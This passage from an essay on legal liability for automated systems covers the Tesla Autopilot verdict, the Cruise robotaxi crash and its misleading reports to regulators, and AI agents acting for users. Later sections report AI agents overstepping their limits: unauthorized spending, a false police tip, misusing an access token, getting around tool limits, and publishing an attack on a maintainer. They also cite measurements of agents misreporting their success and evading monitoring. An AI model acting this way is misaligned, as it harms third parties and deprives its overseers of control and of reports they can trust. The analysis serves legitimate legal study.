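In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the evidence about missing data had prejudiced the jury. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, and that the Constitution caps them at the amount of that compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia back the first cap if the court does not reverse the verdict altogether, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The table shows the amounts at stake if the compensation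 stands.

| Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total | Share of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| As awarded | $243 million | 188% |
| Capped at three times its compensation | $170 million | 132% |
| Capped at an amount equal to its compensation | $85 million | 66% |
| None | $43 million | 33% |

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that the verdict will discourage safety features. In its view, Tesla is paying because it offered one useful technology and a reckless driver misused it. The brief adds that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argues that a car that brakes automatically for objects outside its lane would brake for hazards that aren't there and risk being hit from behind.

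This last point is a good objection to one of the plaintiffs' three proposed improvements. It does not apply to the other two, better monitoring of drivers and limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, because neither would make the car brake. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, so it is relevant that competitors lacked these features. But if industry custom always settled the question, no company would have a reason to be the first to add a safeguard.

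### When liability makes people check

Economists have modeled how dividing liability affects both the user who checks a system and the company that makes it. In Obidzinski and Oytana's 2024 model, the company chooses how many situations the system can handle alone. The user has to deal with the rest, and becomes less attentive as the system handles more. In one of their examples, which has three possible levels of autonomy, each intervention costs the user 40, on top of any harm.

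| Autonomy | How often the user must step in | Average harm when the user steps in | Development cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The high-autonomy system is best for society, even though users are least attentive when supervising it. But a quarter of users do not account for their own inattention, and the maker has to keep its price low to sell to them. If users bear all the harm, the maker earns 11 from the low-autonomy system and 7 from the high-autonomy one, so it builds the low-autonomy system. If the maker bears all the harm, it loses 1 on the low-autonomy system and earns 1 on the high-autonomy one.

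But the maker can also raise its price and sell only to users who know they will be inattentive. Obidzinski and Oytana calculate that it would then earn 2 from the high-autonomy system, and a quarter of users would not buy it. By the same arithmetic, the maker would earn more, 5.5, by selling the low-autonomy system to the aware users for 26, an option their example leaves out. The total cost to society would then be 44.5, compared with 41 when users bore all the harm. Increasing the maker's liability may therefore not improve the product if the maker can respond by selling fewer units.

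*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) looks at software that only gives advice. It finds that users should bear all the liability if they judge the software's accuracy correctly. Users who pay for every mistake put in the right amount of effort and will also pay more for accurate advice, so the maker has a reason to improve accuracy. If users overestimate the accuracy, they put too little effort into their own judgment, and the maker profits from their misplaced trust instead of choosing the best level of accuracy. Moving some liability to the maker can then improve the software and, under certain conditions, also make users try harder.

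De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who can check an AI system's output at a cost. The expert cares about reputation, so has some reason to check even when the developer is liable. Users in this model are not overconfident, but they cannot see how much the developer invests in accuracy, so only liability gives the developer a reason to invest.

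A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A check costs $150 and catches 80% of harmful errors. Each error that gets through costs the patient $100,000 and does $30,000 of damage to the doctor's reputation. The costs in the table exclude the damage to reputation.

| Harmful errors | Cost per case with a check | Cost per case without | Doctor's choice if the doctor is liable | Doctor's choice if the developer is liable |
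|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $350 | $1,000 | Check | Check |
| 1 in 200 | $250 | $500 | Check | Don't check |
| 1 in 2,000 | $160 | $50 | Don't check | Don't check |

In the first row, reputation is enough to make the doctor check. In the second, it isn't, and making the doctor liable halves the cost. In the third, checking is wasteful, and making the developer liable can improve the software further with no loss. The table also illustrates one of De Chiara and colleagues' odder results, that better technology can do harm. If the developer is liable and the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the doctor stops checking and the cost per case rises from $350 to $500.

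Increasing the supervisor's liability helps when checking the output is practical and likely to catch the error, when concern for reputation isn't enough to make the supervisor check, and when the supervisor has a realistic idea of how often the system fails. The supervisor must also be able to pay damages. A possible compromise is to make the developer liable only if the supervisor has checked the output, but a court would need evidence of the check.

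### Doctors and search users

Doctors meet these conditions better than drivers do. They usually have minutes or hours to look at a scan again, and they have the training to judge it. But doctors can also trust an automated system too little. Obidzinski and Oytana cite research by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) which suggests that radiologists make too little use of algorithms' predictions. If a doctor expects to be held liable for following bad advice but not for ignoring good advice, more liability could lead them to use the predictions even less.

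People who read AI-generated search results are in a weaker position than people assigned to supervise a system. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the summaries and generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

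If the court had accepted this defense, a general warning would have made every reader an unpaid supervisor of the summaries. Few readers would check them, because checking takes up most of the time that a summary saves. The person harmed may also be someone other than the reader, who cannot make readers check. Schneier mentions a Canadian musician who is suing Google because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

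Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high if some searches produce no summary, but even a small fraction of that number would be far more than readers could be expected to catch, whereas Google can improve all the summaries at once.

### The case for keeping the human liable

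A supervisor who never pays for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Obidzinski and Oytana extended their 2024 model to let users make an effort to be more attentive. In that extension, users who knew they were prone to inattention made more effort when they bore more of the harm. Vasquez and McGee could both have avoided their crashes by leaving their phones alone. If drivers knew that only the manufacturer would pay, more of them might use their phones at the wheel.

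This is a serious argument against full immunity, which some laws give to the user of a vehicle while the vehicle drives itself. The argument is weaker for supervisors who don't realize that their attention is slipping, because they don't respond to the threat of liability. Drivers also risk their own lives, so the prospect of a lawsuit would have added little to McGee's reasons to avoid hitting a parked car at 62 mph.

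Liability is more likely to affect choices that people make deliberately and in advance, such as starting a television show or restarting Autopilot after it shuts off because they ignored its warnings, than lapses of attention. A court could hold supervisors responsible for those choices and developers responsible for lapses they can expect from even a conscientious person. McGee's crash involved both kinds of failure. The jury's assignment of 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla is reasonable for that crash alone, but Tesla was also deciding how to treat every other driver who kept ignoring its warnings.

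## Who controls the record of what the system did

In the Tesla case, the best evidence of what the car had detected was data that Tesla told the plaintiffs it had never received. Because a company pays only for fault that somebody can prove, it can lower its liability either by making its system safer or by leaving less evidence.

In the earlier braking example, hard braking leads to 50 crashes a year that cost other people $1.5 million, and a $600,000 change would prevent 30 of them. Suppose courts hold the company liable whenever a victim can prove what the software did. If 80% of victims can prove it, the company makes the change and pays $1.08 million a year, including the cost of the change. If the company deletes its recordings so early that only 20% can prove it, it pays $720,000 with the change and $300,000 without it, so it doesn't make the change and the 30 preventable crashes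 still happen. Deleting the recordings early saves the company $780,000 a year.

### From the sensor to the courtroom

A delivery robot's sensors register what made it brake, but engineers decided in advance how much of that data the robot saves and for how long. After an accident, the robotics company holds the recording, and the injured pedestrian may not know it exists. The company's staff also write the first account for the insurer or regulator. The pedestrian usually has to sue to get the recording and must then prove a defect from whatever data has survived, though the new European directive eases this burden.

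The company does not fully control the record, because police can seize the robot, bystanders may have filmed it, and a regulator may require a report. A crash in San Francisco shows how these checks worked when a company held nearly all the evidence.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by engineers.

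The traffic light had turned green for the robotaxi and for a Nissan in the next lane when the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Event | What happened | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| First impact | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane | The Nissan's driver braking, or the pedestrian waiting |
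| Second impact | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and a front wheel ran over her | The robotaxi braking about half a second earlier |
| Dragging | The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph | The robotaxi staying still until a person had checked |

None of this would have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. The police report called that driver "most at fault".

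Responsibility for the second impact is harder to settle. The engineers found that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted so fast. By a human standard, the robotaxi may have done nothing wrong. Koopman replies that it had earlier warning. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, its software predicted that her path and the Nissan's could cross, but did not account for a possible collision. The robotaxi had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

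The dragging was Cruise's own contribution to the harm. Even the engineers accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over about a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. The car stopped again only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse. A court that separated the harm by cause, as the English court did in the bank employee's case, could still hold the Nissan's driver liable for part of the dragging, but Cruise would probably be liable for most of it.

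### What Cruise told the regulators

Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed both impacts and ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes executives preoccupied with correcting these accounts. One of them called the clip an "exonerating video", which was accurate for the first impact. Cruise also gave the clip to the police, who in return let the company take the car away instead of impounding it. The full recording was therefore retrieved from the car at Cruise's premises.

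By the next morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. When Cruise met NHTSA at 10:30 a.m., its staff tried to play a complete 45-second video, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting it. They had prepared an answer about the dragging in case NHTSA asked, but did not raise it themselves. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

An hour later Cruise filed a written report, which had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and added that she had passed "completely" through the robotaxi's lane. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. The ten-day update also left it out, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first complete report to November 3.

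The written account thus covered the harm that Cruise could blame on another driver and left out the harm that it could not.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also amended its reports on four other crashes, all at low speed, to add details about its software and what had happened. Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks that agreement within three years.

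The lawyers' report for Cruise found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators. The lawyers, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports put Cruise in the best possible light. The reports were still detailed enough for an outsider to criticize the car's design, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing its findings and sharing privileged documents.

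The suspension must have cost Cruise far more than the $2 million in penalties. Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down mainly because of how it handled disclosure, rather than because of the crash itself. That is a strong warning to other companies, but Cruise faced these consequences only because officials got the full video and could compare it with what Cruise had told them.

### The federal crash-reporting order

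Cruise had to file its reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order applies to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, not to private owners. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

A crash can be reportable if the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. Without this margin, a company could leave a crash unreported because the software had switched itself off just before impact, as Autopilot did in Key Largo. Meeting this test does not show that the software contributed to the crash, only that it was in use shortly before.

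The 2025 version changed the deadlines and the thresholds.

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within one day and update on the tenth | Report within five days and update if there is material new information |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | Report almost any contact | Report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle |
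| Supervised automation | Report if any vehicle needed towing | Towing alone is no longer enough |

For both kinds of automation, a crash still counts as serious if someone dies or is taken to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit.

The new threshold for minor crashes removes many trivial incidents like those Teoh and colleagues had to filter out. But an operator still has to report a crash in which its robotaxi nudges the car ahead, however small the damage, while it usually doesn't have to report one in which the car behind nudges the robotaxi and causes $800 of damage. Minor rear-end bumps that happen after a robotaxi stops suddenly will therefore tend to disappear from the data, and the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi is the struck car should fall even if nobody drives differently. The operator is also the first to judge whether its vehicle "struck"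 the other.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a company with good remote monitoring may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Companies must pass on new information but do not have to look for it or report how many miles their vehicles drive. They can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and some were blank.

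A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report now risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's civil penalty was about 1% of that maximum.

### How operators describe their own crashes

Jang had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read operators' narratives and decide whether the automated vehicle was the one that struck the other. In 26 crashes, the contact areas recorded on the same form showed that it was. The model recognized only 7 of them. Jang concludes that the model absorbed the operators' framing, although the instructions told it to rely on where the vehicles touched and to ignore fault. (Jang's rear-end ratio is based on the contact data, so it does not have this problem.)

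There are other possible explanations. One is that the instructions defined a struck vehicle as one that was stationary or "lawfully-proceeding" when the other made contact. A robotaxi that enters a junction on green and runs into a car jumping the red light could fit both definitions, and the word "lawfully" may bring back the question of fault. The contact data may also be misleading, because a car that reverses into a stopped robotaxi leaves a mark on the robotaxi's front. Or the model may have defaulted to the usual answer, since the automated vehicle was the striking one in only about one crash in nine. The 27% recognition rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 26 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 46%.

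Human readers seem to have done better. Teoh and colleagues, who could also see the form's other entries, judged the automated vehicle to be the striking vehicle in 14% of the crashes that were possibly serious enough for a police report. The share was 10.7% in Jang's contact data and 4.1% in the language model's classifications. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that careful people can often work out who hit whom. Someone could separate the effect of the operators' wording from that of the model's weaknesses by writing neutral descriptions of the 26 crashes from video and giving them to the same model.

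Jang's evidence of omissions is firmer. Of 112 crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, at least 20 had a narrative that never mentioned it. Narratives also left out the injury in at least 18 of 241 crashes with an injury, and the police agency in 237 of 512 where the form named one. Some writers may have seen no need to repeat what was already on the form, but anyone who relies on the narratives alone will think these crashes were milder than they were.

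### Reasons to record and reasons not to look

A company has to decide what to record before it knows whom the recording will help. A detailed crash log should usually help the company, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were seldom the primary contributor to their crashes. Cruise's video corrected a false story within hours. A log can also be evidence against a developer, as Cruise's was for the dragging, but a company that records nothing gives up its best defense in its other crashes.

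Nobody sues over a near miss, such as a hard stop that the driver behind barely escapes unhurt, so the company has no claim to defeat by studying one. If someone is hurt later, however, the study may show that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. A company that fixes whatever it finds faces less risk, but no company can fix everything. If an engineer lists 200 possible problems and sensibly deals with the worst 40, the other 160 remain on record as written warnings, any of which could look damning after an accident.

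Courts can reduce this effect by asking what a developer should have known, so that ignorance is not a defense. But a victim would then have to show what a study would have found, which is difficult if nobody did one. The number of studies companies avoid for this reason is unknown, and companies also have a reason to do them, since engineers need near misses to improve the software. Liability probably gives companies more reason to keep crash logs than to look for patterns in the thousands of stops that end harmlessly, but a court would need those patterns to judge how predictable a fleet is.

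### Investigation without blame

A body that does not decide who pays can also investigate the facts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash, looks for an accident's probable cause and recommends ways to prevent another. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, although courts can still hear its investigators' factual findings.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts about a crash in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. An empty Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit a 9-year-old who had run out from between stopped cars near a school. The child reported minor injuries. Investigators had video from a school security camera as well as from the car, so they did not have to depend on the company's recording. A Waymo remote agent called 911. After the Cruise crash,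 a bystander made the call, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had ever contacted emergency dispatchers.

In the Cruise crash, such an inquiry would have examined why the software was allowed to move the car before anyone had looked underneath. Cruise's lawyers left safety engineering out of their report. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for a remote operator after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. This advice would be useful to every fleet operator, whoever was at fault for the first impact.

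The board's method has limits. Waymo is a formal party to the Santa Monica investigation, so investigators can draw on the company's expertise, but the company also has a voice in the process. The board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations or to compensate a victim. It investigates only a small number of road crashes, so it could not examine every hard stop by a large fleet.

A protected reporting system could cover near misses without giving companies immunity for crashes. Companies would send their near-miss studies to a safety agency, and victims could not use those studies to prove negligence. The raw recordings of any crash would stay available to victims, and a company that lost them would have to prove that its system had worked properly. Victims would lose some evidence of what the company knew, which is a real drawback, but companies could no longer reduce their risk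 of lawsuits by not studying near misses.

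## AI agents that act for a user

An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools in pursuit of a goal. While a crash recording usually has to cover only a few seconds of driving, an agent may work for hours before anything goes wrong. The user who set the goal may be asleep when that happens, and the harm may fall on someone who never dealt with the agent.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost 4,000 euros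 to attend.

Heyneman had authorized the goal but not the sponsorship, so the point at which the agent went too far is fairly clear. That point is harder to identify when the user has permitted every step.

### An empty apartment in January

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to keep the heating bill for an empty apartment as low as possible until a new tenant arrives. A smart-home company offers the agent, which runs on another developer's AI model. At setup, the landlord allowed the agent to read the rental calendar, set the thermostat and manage alerts.

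1. The agent reads in the calendar that nobody will be there for three weeks.
2. It lowers the thermostat to 40°F.
3. The low-temperature alarm starts sending the landlord several messages a night, and the agent mutes it because the low temperature is intentional.
4. On the coldest night of the month, a pipe in an outside wall freezes and bursts. The water does $40,000 of damage to a neighbor's apartment below.

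The landlord had permitted both lowering the heat and muting the alarm, but had never considered what would happen if both were done at once. Lowering the heat was a modest risk while the alarm worked, and muting the alarm would have been harmless if the apartment had been warm.

The smart-home company could probably have prevented the flood at the lowest cost, because a single rule could stop the agent from muting the alarm for any customer while the heat is low. The model's developer may supply thousands of businesses and know little about pipes. The landlord could have specified a minimum temperature but would have had to think of the danger first, and the neighbor could not have prevented the flood.

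### Tool, product or employee

If the law treats the agent as the landlord's tool, like a drill, the landlord is responsible for what it does. In the strictest version, the landlord pays the whole $40,000. Under ordinary negligence law, the neighbor must first show that a careful landlord would not have left the heating to software in January without setting a minimum. If the neighbor cannot show this and nobody else is liable, the neighbor bears the loss. Yao would reserve the tool approach for software such as calculators and search engines, where the user controls each step and decides what to do with the result. The landlord gave one instruction and made none of the later choices.

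If the agent is treated as a product, the neighbor's claim is against the companies. The neighbor would argue that an agent able to mute a freeze alarm while the heat is low has a defective design, and that a safer design would have cost very little. This is a strong argument under the risk-utility test, but the developer will reply that it supplied a general model and that the smart-home company chose the tools and permissions.

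A federal court in Florida has allowed claims of this type to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blames a companion chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, including product liability claims insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. Like the Air Canada decision and the German ruling on Google's search summaries, it concerns what software told people, so it gives only limited guidance on an agent that signs contracts or controls a thermostat.

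The third approach compares the agent to an employee. A human caretaker who turned down the heat and disconnected the alarm would have been careless while doing the job, so the landlord, as the employer, would be liable even if the landlord had not been careless. An employer usually escapes liability only if the employee departed substantially from the job for the employee's own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. The employer remains liable for a smaller departure, called a detour.

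This approach helps the neighbor, who would not have to prove that the landlord or either company was careless. But courts would have to extend the rule to software and decide who counts as the employer. The landlord set the goal, while the smart-home company set the limits and is the only one of the two that can change how the agent behaves.

Under Roman law, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, a master was fully liable for a slave's business dealings if the master had ordered them, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund that the slave managed. A similar limit might suit an AI agent that overspends. It would do little for the neighbor, who could recover no more than the landlord's heating budget, which might be $200 for January.

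### Finding where the agent left the task

Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find the point where it departed from what the user had authorized. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained shared activity in terms of people's plans fitting together. Yao doesn't claim that an AI system can truly share a plan, only that users often treat it as a partner and check it less as a result. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

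- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking, such as one that was irreversible, affected other people or had legal consequences?

If the chain connects the sponsorship to the user's goal, the agent was choosing a means to that goal, and Yao applies the rule for independent contractors. A client who specifies the result but not the method generally isn't liable for a contractor's carelessness. Heyneman would therefore not be liable for the sponsorship unless he had knowingly given the agent authority to make such deals. The developer, deployer or tool provider might be liable for letting the agent make them without a spending cap or a request for approval.

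If nothing connects the user's goal to the harmful step, Yao treats the agent as being on a frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer faces strict product liability. Yao's example, based on the *Garcia* complaint and a related Texas case, is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm although nobody asked it to.

In the apartment example, the muted alarm can be traced clearly to the heating bill, and the agent had permission to mute the alarm. Muting it without asking arguably put the neighbor at risk, so one of the companies would pay. But Yao asks courts to classify a specific harmful step, and neither step here was very dangerous by itself, so a court would have to treat the two together as one step.

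The analogies with human workers are also incomplete because software, unlike a careless contractor or an employee acting outside the job, cannot be sued. Yao therefore assigns the software's share of liability to the developer or deployer. That may be a good result, but it doesn't follow from the contractor rule, since a shop that sells a plumber a blowtorch is not normally liable when the plumber sets fire to a house. The better reason to hold the companies liable is that they can limit what the agent does for every customer at once.

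### Evidence of fault and existing law

Mukherjee and Chang's framework, Operational Agency, treats an AI agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of its makers' care. In the apartment example, a court using the framework would ask why the agent muted the alarm, whether it had taken the weather into account, and why no rule prevented the combination. The answers would probably count against the smart-home company.

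The framework can also protect a defendant. A company that had tested the alarm and built in a minimum temperature could cite both to show that it took care. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did, this evidence would show no human fault, and the neighbor would receive no compensation.

Mukherjee and Chang give another example of a lawful request with an unlawful result. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user did not do the copying, did not know about it and had no practical way to supervise it, and the developer can point to the system's many lawful uses. They argue that nobody might therefore be liable under present copyright rules.

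Herbosch is more confident in existing law. Courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have helped. The main change Herbosch proposes is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is fully strict. If the training data had included too few examples of unheated buildings in winter, the neighbor would not have to prove that a better design existed. However, every copy of the model would have the same gap, which makes it look more like a design defect. A court would also still have to decide how much data is adequate.

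| Approach | What decides the case | Who pays the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, strict version | Who gave the instruction | Landlord |
| Tool, negligence | Whether the landlord was careless | Landlord, or else the neighbor |
| Product | Whether the design was defective | Smart-home company, developer or both |
| Employee | Whether a human worker would have been careless | Landlord, unless the company counts as the employer |
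| Yao's interaction test | Whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking | One or both companies, and perhaps the landlord after an informed waiver |
| Operational Agency | What the agent's design shows about human fault | Whoever was at fault, or else the neighbor |
| Herbosch | Care and defects under adjusted existing law | Developer and smart-home company |

Making the landlord pay would have little effect on future floods, because one landlord may never have another such accident. The product approach and Yao's test prevent harm better because they make the companies pay. But they depend on the court choosing the right company, because the company that set the permissions has no reason to change them if only the developer pays.

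### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed several cases in which its agents took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool.

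Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, without giving a name or contact details. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

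The tip did little damage. Police found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. The police were also angry that Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and about nine more to tell them.

Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user in this case, so it had no other company to share the blame with. It was clearly the cheapest cost avoider, since it could have blocked form submissions or run the test on saved copies of web pages. The police could have required a name, but that might discourage real witnesses. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built a tool that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it had described. The fix shows that prevention was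 possible, though American courts generally don't accept a later precaution as proof of earlier negligence.

Legal responsibility is much less clear. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune mentions a lawsuit or a criminal charge. False-report offenses usually require a person who knows the report is false, and Anthropic's staff apparently learned of the tip only on September 28. A negligence claim requires damage, and a message in a spam folder causes very little.

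In some of the other cases, the loss is easier to measure. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Under Yao's test, the query was a means to the researcher's goal, so Anthropic, as the developer, would be responsible rather than the researcher. This test doesn't settle whether such a query breaks a computer-misuse law, because those laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended.

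The number of similar cases is also unknown. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behavior occurred. The company was still searching its records and planned to report further cases.

### Whether the next surprise is foreseeable

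As with the household cleaning robot, negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer's argument that nobody could have predicted a particular false tip would not by itself show that the harm was unforeseeable. Yao cites a 2024 article in which Anat Lior argues that AI systems' failures to do what people intend are foreseeable as a class, even when no single failure is. Yao agrees that this helps establish a duty of care but points out that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

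Measurements now support Lior's argument. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorization. If sessions are independent, someone who runs 50 of them has about a 64% chance of encountering at least one case of a behavior that occurs in 2% of sessions. The study counted misbehavior rather than injuries, but a developer that knows these findings can hardly claim that further unauthorized merges are unforeseeable.

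Two later disclosures could not have warned anyone involved in the Philadelphia tip on July 18. Anthropic published its first report on a more serious group of cybersecurity incidents on July 30, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behavior in September. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, are more useful evidence because the company acknowledges that they had already described milder forms of the recklessness behind its cybersecurity incidents. The test instructions are better evidence still, because whoever prohibited purchases and destructive submissions had foreseen that the model might do something unwanted on a real website.

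Since October, a company that releases a browsing agent would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it submitting a false form. It could still avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable precautions. The description of the risk also has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. A developer who reads "the agent may submit forms" or "the agent may mute alarms" knows what to test and restrict, but "the agent may do something unexpected" is too general to help prevent an accident.

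Public reports that agents misbehave also warn users, but a developer's argument that the landlord should therefore have expected trouble deserves less weight, because only the companies can see which actions go wrong and how often. Courts should also be careful about using a company's own disclosures against it. If its published reports become the main evidence against it after an accident, the company has a reason to publish less, much as companies have a reason not to study near misses.

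### Confirmation prompts and contract terms

Many agents ask for approval before they act. Yao cites Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding tools that can require permission for risky technical operations. Yao wants agents to ask before legally important steps too, such as making large payments or publishing claims about a person.

In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Its operator had given it broad freedom to write a blog and reportedly had not read the post first. A prompt that displayed the post could have prevented the harm, but only if the operator read it. Yao concedes that users may get used to such prompts, and nobody has yet tested the proposed standard.

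Suppose the apartment has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each winter, so the expected harm is $400 per winter, and the smart-home company pays unless the landlord approved the agent's action.

| Safeguard | Floods prevented | Expected harm left | Company's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $400 | $400 |
| Prompt before every change, 100 a month | 10% | $360 | $0 |
| Prompt only before muting the alarm with the heat low | 80% | $80 | $0 |
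| Minimum temperature in the software | 100% | $0 | $0 |

All three safeguards end the company's liability, so it will choose the cheapest to build. That may well be the prompt before every change, which prevents only a tenth of the floods. If courts ignored approvals that an ordinary user would give without understanding the danger, the company would owe $360 when using that prompt and would have good reason to build a better safeguard.

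When an agent asks a user to approve an action, the wording of the request matters as much as the number of requests. "Mute low-temperature alerts?" sounds harmless to a landlord, while "The apartment is at 40°F and the pipes may freeze. Mute the alarm?" includes the fact that makes the decision easy. An agent that checks each action separately would never produce the second version.

Users can also turn prompts off. Yao would let an informed, specific waiver increase the user's share of the fault, but not treat it as permission for every later act. That seems right. A landlord who turns off prompts about lowering the heat at night has made a real choice, but clicking "allow the agent to manage alerts" months earlier does not amount to agreeing to risk a flood.

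Contract terms can move the loss even further from the company. Its terms of service might make the landlord responsible for everything the agent does and require the landlord to reimburse the company for any damages it owes. The neighbor never agreed to those terms and can still sue the company. But if the landlord can afford to reimburse the company and a court enforces the clause, the company loses its financial reason to add the minimum temperature. Colorado's new law prevents some such transfers between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases.

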